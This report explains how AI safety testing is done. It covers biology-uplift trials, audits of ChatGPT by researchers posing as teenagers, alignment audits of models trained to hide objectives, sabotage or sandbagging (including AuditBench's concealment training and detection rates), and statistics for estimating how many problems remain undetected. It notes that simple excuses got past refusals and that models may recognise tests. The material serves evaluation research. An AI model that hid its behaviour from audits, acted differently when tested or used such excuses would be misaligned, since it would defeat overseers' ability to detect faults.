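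Access to a capable model did not by itself make people good at using it. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked for a link between use and performance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them.

### Wrong advice or a lack of practical skill

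*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations and gives a less reassuring explanation of the trial's result than a lack of practical skill. Some people had taken the trial as proof that practical skill protects against misuse, because a novice can't learn to handle delicate materials from text. The paper looks at a task that began with planning on a computer. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

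However, many participants had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original data implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

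Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A red-teaming judge that gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, as StrongREJECT does, could count such an answer as a successful attack. The safeguard would still have failed, but the result would overstate how much the failure helped the attacker.

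Uplift has been much larger on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices. Ten from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That ratio doesn't show how often either group was right. If the internet group had got 5% of answers right, for example, the AI group would have got about 21%.

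Even on computer-based tasks, novices may not get the full benefit of a model. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The novices may have used weaker models, but part of the gap could come from their asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers.

Earlier results also vary with the task and the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 randomised trial with 15 red-teaming groups that found no significant benefit. It also lists a later trial in which the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4.

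A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only whether it adds to the help people can already get. Reflection, the developer of Beam, tested this by asking novices to write plans for a hypothetical biological threat. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another company's model. *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* states that the study was not statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. A trial this small can detect only very large differences. For example, if the outcome had been pass or fail and no Kimi K3 users had passed, at least five of the ten Beam users would have had to pass for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided test.

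Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Someone with laboratory training can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so a trial with novices could underestimate the danger from skilled attackers. But there are far more novices than experts, so even a little help could increase the number of people able to do harm. Testing only one group would miss a large part of the risk.

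### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers cannot ethically ask vulnerable children to test whether a chatbot will harm them, but adults can pose as teenagers. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an audit of ChatGPT that used three invented 13-year-olds. One discussed self-harm, another eating disorders and the third drugs and alcohol. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reports that each persona had a script of 20 prompts.

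ChatGPT usually gave a warning but then often gave detailed, personalised advice that could have harmed a child, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). When it refused, the researchers could easily get around this by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation. KIRO 7 reports that a local radio newsroom ran its own test and confirmed some of the findings.

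The researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale and classified 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. Altiorem's summary of the audit, *Fake friend*, gives a rate of 66% for questions about eating disorders. Nearly half of the harmful responses offered a personalised follow-up, which might have kept a distressed teenager talking about the same subject.

The 1,200 responses in Commbox's *Fake friend* came through the API, while the three personas had ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The 53% therefore doesn't measure what a 13-year-old with an account would have received, because the chat product may have had different instructions and filters. The personas' conversations are better evidence about the product, but there were only three personas. The results also describe models from August 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its main models several times since.

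The 53% figure also doesn't measure how often teenagers receive harmful advice, because the researchers chose the questions. If they used all 60 scripted prompts equally, they sent each one 20 times, and a single prompt that always produced a harmful answer would account for 20 of the 638 harmful answers. A different set of questions could easily have produced a rate of 20% or 80%.

This kind of audit falls between red-teaming and ordinary use. A teenager who asks how to hide an eating disorder is asking for harmful information but is also the person it would harm. The excuses that got past refusals were basic jailbreaks that a real teenager could think of without any technical knowledge. How easily they worked is a more useful finding than the overall percentage, because it doesn't depend on knowing how often teenagers ask these questions.

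### Audits led by users

In a user-led audit, people who use a system choose what to test, whereas someone posing as a user tests only what the researcher thought to ask. Actual users can therefore report problems that the developer never considered. For example, a wheelchair user might notice that a travel chatbot keeps recommending stations without lifts, even though each answer looks reasonable to an engineer.

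Public exercises have given users some of this control. The red-teamers at the 2024 CAMLIS conference had qualified through the ARIA pilot exercise, and Kennedy and colleagues describe them as a team with varied backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. They also assessed the six risk categories used in the test, so they could criticise the test as well as the products. But the organisers had already chosen the categories and the products, which limited the users' control.

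The DEF CON participant who asked OLMo about invented laws had more freedom, because they chose which claim in the model card to test. The developer responded by adding a warning to the model card. This is a weaker remedy than fixing the model, especially since few people read a model card before asking a legal question.

A developer can estimate how common a reported problem is by reviewing a random sample of real conversations on the same subject. For example, if a user reports an invented law and reviewers find invented laws in 12 of 2,000 legal conversations, the rate is about 0.6%. The developer can measure the rate again after a fix. Privacy rules may prevent outsiders from reading real conversations. A second model can simulate the user instead, but its questions may differ from those people actually ask.

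## Audits of models with planted problems

Reviewing real conversations can show how common a reported problem is, but not how many problems have gone unreported. To measure what share of problems auditors find, researchers can train a model to have a particular problem, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. If the researchers plant 20 problems and the auditors find 12, they have found 60%. Researchers can also include unaltered models to see how often auditors report a problem that isn't there. Statistical methods can estimate the total number of problems without planting any, but they rely on assumptions about how the auditors search.

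Most studies that plant problems in models test alignment audits, which look for aims or habits that a developer didn't intend, such as quietly favouring one country's interests. These audits are harder than most jailbreak testing because the auditor may start with no idea of what is wrong, whereas a jailbreak tester usually has a list of forbidden requests.

### Human auditors

In the best-known study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, then trained it further to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three identified it. The study shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective, but it covered only one model with one hidden aim, so its result isn't an estimate of the share of hidden problems that an audit would catch.

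Anthropic later tested the audit it uses before releasing its models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models.

Five models are too few to establish an error rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both benign models in this test. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current Claude models that were openly trying to sabotage the company.

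### Automated auditors

Human auditors are hard to find, and they can't repeat an audit of the same model once they know what problem was planted in it. A program can start each audit without that knowledge. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such programs, all built on language models.

One auditing agent investigates a model freely, using chat, data analysis and tools that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic tried it on the model from the 2025 game, and its success rate was 13%, according to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. If each run had an independent 13% chance, at least one of ten runs would find the hidden aim about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). But someone would then have to pick the right answer from ten conflicting reports, so a single verdict based on all ten could be right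 much less often.

Another agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of the problems a model might have, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The remaining agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. A developer who relied on the other 12% could try to fix a problem the model doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

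### AuditBench

A handful of planted problems can't show which auditing methods work best, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to programming problems that can't be solved.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on thousands of example conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents saying that evaluators had observed it in the model. Many of the resulting models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to admit it, using a milder and a stronger method. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four models for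 each behaviour, or 56 in total. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did, so any failed audit had missed a behaviour that was present.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if a judge model marked any of the ten as correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

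### What access and tools add

The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. Three of the other tools let it make the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer whose first words the agent had chosen. A model trained not to disclose the behaviour in its own replies may still reveal it in these unfamiliar formats.

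| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chosen first words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
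| Internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

These text tools were useless until a helper model wrote varied prompts for them, up to 100 at a time. On its own, the agent often ignored the tools, and it never used raw text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The helper may have worked partly because it let the agent read far more of the audited model's output on the same budget, since the 25,000-token limit didn't include what the tools returned.

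The text tools can expose what a model learned from, as they did with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. To trigger this behaviour in an ordinary chat, an auditor would have to claim to work at Anthropic, which the agent rarely thought to do. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there, presumably because its training material contained many such users. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

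Access to the model's internals helped the agent on only one group of models. Five tools for reading or changing internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models that learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. Where the concealment training was stronger, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

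The models' internals often contained the answer. On the model that fakes programming solutions, one tool picked up activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The low rates are therefore partly due to the agent, a small model, using evidence poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of what the tools reveal as they improve.

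Other studies suggest that deeper access sometimes helps. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another, an agent compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training, and identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. An outside auditor could do this only if the developer also shared the earlier version of the model.

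### Which problems auditors miss

The training method affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. On the second group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Raw text completion was the best tool overall, mainly because it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, so testing it only on those models would greatly overstate how well it works.

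Behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find by chatting, but those that appear only when a particular subject comes up were harder. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when someone mentions a specific law. On one version of this model, auditors identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable topics, 14 with a tool that describes the activity in words, and 15 with two of the text tools with a helper. These counts may be somewhat high, because this was one of the 12 models on which the researchers had developed their tools.

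Auditing methods differ in which planted problems they miss. Petri did slightly worse than plain chat overall, but it holds long conversations, and its summaries helped the agent find the model that gives in to users even when they are wrong. The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries and 17 of 64 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, however, the agent succeeded 37 times with the summaries and 60 times without. Running both methods would probably catch more than running the better one twice. Petri was also at a disadvantage here because most of its standard scenarios test for serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

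### False alarms

AuditBench's success rates don't penalise wrong answers. The agent had to submit ten predictions in each audit, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. If every successful audit contained exactly one correct prediction, about 94% of the agent's predictions would have been wrong even with the best tool. Ten predictions also give the judge ten chances to accept a loose match. Some of the predictions counted as wrong may describe real faults, though, because the researchers didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had.

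False leads also made the agent miss planted problems. Pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. This lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points on the models that were otherwise easiest to audit. Petri's summaries lowered it by 5 points on the same models. After reading them, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

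For a developer, an audit's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. The table shows the results for a hypothetical set of 2,000 models, 100 of which have a serious hidden problem, if an audit wrongly flags 10% of the sound models and catches either 51% or 22% of the problems. Those detection rates are close to AuditBench's averages for its easiest and hardest groups.

| | Audit catches 51% | Audit catches 22% |
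|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 51 | 22 |
| Sound models flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 10% |
| Chance that an unflagged model has a problem | 2.8% | 4.4% |

Before the audit, the chance that any one model had a problem was 5%. A clean result from the weaker audit lowers that only to 4.4%. How much a clean audit should reassure anyone therefore depends on whether real problems resemble the easy planted ones or the hard ones.

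### From planted problems to real ones

Real problems are probably harder to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were given a short period of extra training for a single purpose, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and easily readable part of a model. A fault that develops gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace. The planted behaviours are also an odd mix. One model gets steadily more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and the rate at which auditors detect that is a poor guide to how often they would notice a model weakening its developer's security.

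Planted problems could sometimes be harder to find than real ones. An auditor has little reason to guess that a model expresses concern for the dignity of furniture, whereas developers already watch real models for familiar faults such as flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a weaker auditor than the models now available.

Automated agents have found problems that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude 4, a tendency to drift into spiritual themes, and Anthropic has since used auditing agents in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These discoveries show that the agents work on real models, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without a full list of those models' problems. A developer could make a rough estimate by checking how many of the faults users report after release were already in the audit report. This estimate would leave out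 faults that both the audit and users missed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. If it does, a detection rate measured on planted models that didn't recognise the audit will be too high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also acknowledges that some problems may appear only in particular contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

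The same report argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the company's own alignment assessment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

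This criticism is serious because a model's limited ability is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives, and the case for safety must then rest more on the audits. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's reasoning but didn't test its models. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators. With that access, an outside group could give the company's auditors a mix of sound models and models with realistic planted faults, without saying which were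 which, and publish both the misses and the false alarms.

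## How many problems remain unfound

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real system, as auditors do when they plant 20 in a model. Testers therefore have to estimate how many problems they have missed from the ones they have found. Most of the methods for doing this come from usability testing and ecology.

### The usability-testing model

Suppose a chatbot has N problems, and every evaluator, working alone, has the same chance *p* of finding each one. An evaluator misses a given problem with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* evaluators all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected share of problems that at least one of them finds is therefore

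share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this discovery curve to 11 studies of software such as word processors and telephone banking. The average *p* was 0.31. At that value, five evaluators find 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69^5 = 0.84) and 15 find more than 99%. However, *p* varied a lot between studies. For a suite of office programs it was only 0.12, so five evaluators would find 47%.

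The model also lets a team estimate partway through a test how many problems are left. If one evaluator finds 10 problems on average and a pair finds 16 between them, then

*p* = 2 − 16/10 = 0.4

N = 10/0.4 = 25

and about nine problems remain after two evaluators. Estimates from so few people are unreliable. In the 11 studies, their standard deviation was 21% of the observed total with four people and 9% with six.

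A more serious weakness is the assumption that all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose half the problems have a *p* of 0.60 and half have a *p* of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, but five evaluators find 99% of the easy half and less than 10% of the hard half, which is 54% of all the problems.

| Evaluators | Found if every *p* is 0.31 | Found if half are 0.60 and half 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
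| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 15 | over 99% | 63% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 82% |

The second curve flattens early because the easy problems run out, so it can look like the curve of a system with few problems. If this system has 100 problems, one evaluator finds 31 on average and two find 44, and the formulas above estimate a total of 53. Five evaluators would find about 54 and might conclude that they had found them all.

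Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They argued that a single curve would still work, because independent Poisson processes add up to another Poisson process. That is true of the total number of detections, including repeats, but the number of distinct problems grows more slowly because many later detections repeat the easy ones. The curves fitted their data well, though they noticed that the model tended to underestimate the total number of problems slightly.

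### Whether five users are enough

Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, turned the curve into a well-known rule for spending a testing budget. He recommended that a team that can afford 15 users run three tests with five users each and fix the design after each test, because the later tests check the fixes and can reveal problems that more obvious faults had hidden. He limited the rule to users who resemble one another and use the product in similar ways. The 1993 paper had estimated that 16 evaluations would be worth their cost in a medium-sized project, although four gave the highest return per dollar.

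The best-known counterexample is a study by Spool and Schroeder, in which 49 people shopped on four websites. *Usability testing* (Bastien, 2010) reports that the first five participants found only 35% of the problems. Some serious problems, which stopped people from buying what they wanted, appeared only with the 13th and 15th participants. Under the simple model, finding 35% with five people implies a *p* of about 0.08, and finding 85% would take about 22 people. Bastien suggests that the product type and the task may explain the difference. The earlier studies had tested older kinds of software, while online shoppers make many personal choices.

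The share of problems a group finds also depends on chance. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, which matches Nielsen's prediction. But individual groups of five ranged from 55% to 99%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. These are shares of the problems that the 60 users found between them, so they leave out any problem that all 60 missed.

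The five-user rule is also limited to common problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that five users find 85% of the problems that affect more than about a third of users. A team that changes the users or the tasks has to start again. Testers would need 189 users for an 85% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in 100.

A small study of a search engine for archaeologists shows that the number of problems found can level off because the testers are too similar. Brandsen, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain*, collected 68 comments from ten users and merged them into 31 issues. Few new issues appeared after the fifth user, but the ninth, the only one who worked in commercial excavation, raised two. The users came from three professional groups (academic,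 commercial and government), and 18 of the 31 issues each came from a single group. Brandsen and colleagues suggest that the right number may be five users from each group.

A general-purpose chatbot is more like the shopping sites than the word processors, because its users can ask for almost anything. Five red-teamers with the same background could easily stop finding new problems even though a biologist or a Gujarati speaker would still find many.

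### Simulated users and automated inspection

AI agents make it cheap to run many more evaluators. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had a model play 32 different people, including a retired nurse and a physicist. Each simulated user talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.4 about 15 tasks, scored the conversation and kept a diary of any issues. After the researchers merged duplicates, the number of distinct issues grew as

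distinct issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

where N is now the number of simulated users. The formula gives about 8 issues for one user, 20 for four and 85 for all 32.

The simulated users' scores became fairly reliable well before the users had found most of the issues. Jung and Na measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means that another panel of the same size would rate the tasks similarly. It rose from 0.29 with one simulated user to 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with 32. But eight users reported only 42% of the issues that the full panel did, so stable scores are poor evidence that testers have found most of the problems.

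Unlike the usability-testing curve, this curve has no ceiling. Doubling the number of simulated users always adds 61% more issues (2^0.69 = 1.61), so 64 users would find about 137 issues, and the formula can't give a total. The number of issues in a real chatbot may still be finite. A power law can fit the early part of a curve that flattens later, and 32 users may be too few to show where that happens.

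Repeated conversations with a chatbot vary enough to produce much the same curves without different personas. When Jung and Na ran 32 identical agents with no persona, the exponent was 0.67 and reliability rose from 0.30 to 0.93. But the personas did seem to affect what the agents found, since those playing experts reported issues in 114 categories, compared with 60 for those playing novices.

The 85 issues are those the agents recorded in their diaries, and nobody checked whether each one was a real fault. False reports could keep the curve rising after the real issues had all been found. The agents were looking for unhelpful or inaccurate answers as well as safety issues, so the exponent may be different for jailbreaks.

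Model-based inspection can also find more problems than a small team of experts. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots of two apps and had it check them against ten standard design principles. It found 73% of the usability issues in one app and 77% in the other, while five experienced evaluators together found 57% and 63%. GPT-4 was better than the evaluators at spotting inconsistent layouts, but it misinterpreted some interface elements and often missed problems that involved more than one screen.

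These percentages are for usability faults, such as a confusing label, not ways of misusing a product. False reports don't lower them, which matters because the researchers' prompts asked for at least two problems under each principle. Studies like this measure coverage against a master list of issues, so overlooking a fault that isn't on the list doesn't lower anyone's score.

### How merging changes the curve

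Drawing a discovery curve requires deciding which findings show the same problem. Jung and Na merged issues whose embeddings were similar enough. With all 32 simulated users, merging cut the number of observations by about 75%.

The threshold for "similar enough" changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. When Jung and Na varied it widely, the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, so doubling the panel would add between 39% and 87% more issues. They chose a narrower range of thresholds by reading the merged groups, and within it the exponent ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. Each extra user added less than the one before at every threshold they tried, but a forecast of how many issues the next 32 users would find depends on the threshold.

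Whether the total seems finite can depend on how similar two items must be to count as the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to count distinct kinds of short text items collected for several benchmark tasks. When two items had to share at least half of their words to count as the same kind, nearly every item was new and the total seemed unlimited. When they had to share only a quarter, the same data gave estimated totals from about 191 for one task to 550 for another.

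A red team can reduce this problem by merging findings that share a fix. If one change to the filter would stop two attacks, they count as the same flaw. This rule is harder to automate than comparing wording, and someone may have to make the change to learn whether it stops both attacks, but the resulting count is useful to engineers because it reflects the number of fixes needed.

### Estimates from repeated findings

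Testers can also estimate the total from how often they have found the same problems. The simplest method uses the overlap between two evaluators. Suppose A finds 20 problems, B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 15 problems, or 40%. If A found the same share of all the problems, then 20 is 40% of the total:

total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the two evaluators found 29 distinct problems, so about 21 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If some problems are much easier to find than others, the estimate is too low, because both evaluators find the easy ones and the overlap is large. Nielsen and Landauer's formula for two evaluators has the same weakness, because it is equivalent to this calculation when both find equally many problems.

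The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question: how likely is the next finding to show a new problem? According to *Besting Good--Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing as part of the wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. It needs only the number of problems found exactly once. The invented test at the start of this report had 400 findings that showed 30 distinct problems. If 12 of those problems appeared only once, then

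chance that the next finding is new = 12 / 400 = 3%

This works because each of the 400 findings was equally likely to have come last. The last finding would have been new only if no other finding showed the same problem, which is true of 12 of the 400.

The 3% is the chance that the next successful attempt reveals a new problem. In the invented test, 4% of attempts succeeded, so the chance that the next attempt of any kind reveals a new problem is 0.12%, or about one in 830. The estimate also doesn't show how many problems remain, since the 3% could come from one moderately rare problem or from a thousand very rare ones.

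Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total by also using the number of problems found exactly twice. If that number is 4, then

total = 30 + 12² / (2 × 4) = 30 + 18 = 48

If many more problems have turned up once than twice, many others have probably not turned up at all. The expected number still missing would be 18 if all the rare problems were equally rare. The true number tends to be higher when their rarity varies, so statisticians treat the estimated total of 48 as a minimum. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts, and would rise from 48 to 66 if two problems, rather than four, had been found twice.

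A cruder method, described in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), gives a much lower total. It divides the number of kinds of problem found by the Good–Turing estimate of the share of findings they account for, which here gives 30 / 0.97, or about 31. This is probably too low, because the method assumes that the missing problems are about as common as the known ones, and problems are usually missed because they are rarer.

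For deciding whether to continue a test, the more useful number may be how many new problems a little more work would reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) lists a method for this called the Good–Toulmin estimate. For another 100 findings, a quarter as many as the test already has, its first two terms give

new problems = 0.25 × 12 − 0.25² × 4 = 2.75

and the remaining terms are usually tiny. The team could expect about three new problems from another 2,500 attempts.

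These methods all depend on problems seen once or twice, so errors in merging and judging findings affect their estimates more than the count of problems found. Suppose the analyst splits the problem of non-English requests into twelve problems, one for each language, and six of them appear in only one finding each. The count rises from 30 to 41, but the Chao1 estimate rises from 48 to about 82. False findings can also raise the estimate, because a judge's random mistakes often look like problems seen once. If 4 of the 12 problems seen once are mistakes, removing them lowers the Chao1 estimate from 48 to 34. Testers should therefore check the problems seen once by hand before estimating the total.

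### How software testers use the estimates

Fuzzing tests software automatically by feeding it a huge number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. If a week of fuzzing finds no vulnerabilities, some may still exist. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating fuzzing like an ecological survey of rainforest insects, with each input as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the software as a species.

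Suppose a fuzzer has sent a million inputs, and 50 routes through the program's code have each come up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new route is 50 in a million, or 0.005%. If an input that triggers a vulnerability always takes a new route, the chance that the next input reveals the first vulnerability is at most that. The security team can decide whether this is low enough or estimate how much longer the fuzzer has to run to reach a target such as one in 100 million.

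Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. They were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to what it had already found. But the estimates give the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, which may differ from the chance that a user will, because people don't send software random inputs.

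*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same calculation to users. If *n* is the number of user encounters recorded during a trial release, and *s* is the number of defects that came up exactly once, then *s*/*n* is an upper bound on the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect. The bound reflects how people use the product, so a fault on the sign-in screen counts for much more than ten faults in an obscure menu.

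The bound holds on average but not in every sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true risk averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs more certainty has to add a margin for sampling error.

The estimate also depends on whether encounters are counted by defect report or by user. Suppose 1,000 people try a product, 50 of them each run into one defect, and 5 defects affect only one person each. The chance that the next defect report describes a new defect is about 5/50, or 10%, while the chance that the next user runs into a new defect is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. To calculate this, developers need automatic records of how many users ran into each defect, because a public bug list usually has one entry per defect, however many people it affected. The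 bound also applies only to the version tested, because repairing a fault that blocked a feature can expose users to other defects in that feature.

### What red-teaming does to the assumptions

The overlap method requires evaluators to work independently, but red-teamers often read the same published jailbreaks and copy one another. Suppose B learned three of the six shared problems from A. Without those three, B would have found 12 problems, including three that A also found, and the estimated total would rise from 50 to 80. Copying also turns problems seen once into problems seen several times, which usually lowers the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates.

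Specialisation, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. A biologist and a hacker may find only one problem in common because they test different subjects. If one finds 20 problems and the other 15, the estimated total is 300 (20 × 15 ÷ 1), even if each has found nearly everything in their own subject. Estimating the total separately for each subject avoids this, provided that at least two people test each one.

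One busy tester can also distort the estimates. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, successes rose steadily with attempts, and one participant used a single template in 63 successful attacks. Counting each problem only once per tester removes such repeats. Chao1 then works almost unchanged, using the number of problems that exactly one tester found and the number that exactly two found.

Red-teamers also change tactics, while the Good–Turing estimate predicts only what the same kind of search will find next. A team that has tested only typed requests might calculate a 3% chance that its next finding is new, then find many new problems when it starts putting requests in images. If an automated attacker has learned to repeat one successful trick, it will produce thousands of findings but hardly any problems seen only once, so the estimate will fall towards zero although the system is no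 safer.

Böhme's results suggest that the estimates can remain usable when testing adapts to some extent. But fuzzers run millions of inputs and mostly change them in small steps, whereas a person can switch to a completely different approach in an afternoon.

The system can also change during testing. OpenAI worked to block each universal jailbreak that AISI reported while testing GPT-5.6, which made sense for safety but makes an overlap estimate impossible. If a developer repairs all 20 problems that A found before B starts, the two lists won't overlap and the formula will divide by zero. Repairing only some of them will make the estimate too high.

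A team that wants a usable estimate could freeze one version of the product, keep the testers apart for the first few days, and set aside part of the budget for attempts drawn at random from a fixed list of goals and techniques. FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations of known techniques are closer to such a sample than its 500 expert-guided ones. The estimate would cover only problems that those techniques can reveal, so experts could spend the rest of the budget looking for others. The team could then test the estimator by planting, for example, 20 problems and calculating an estimate from the planted ones it finds. The result should be close to 20.

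### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers also need to know how often the remaining problems will cause harm. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. In a product with a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

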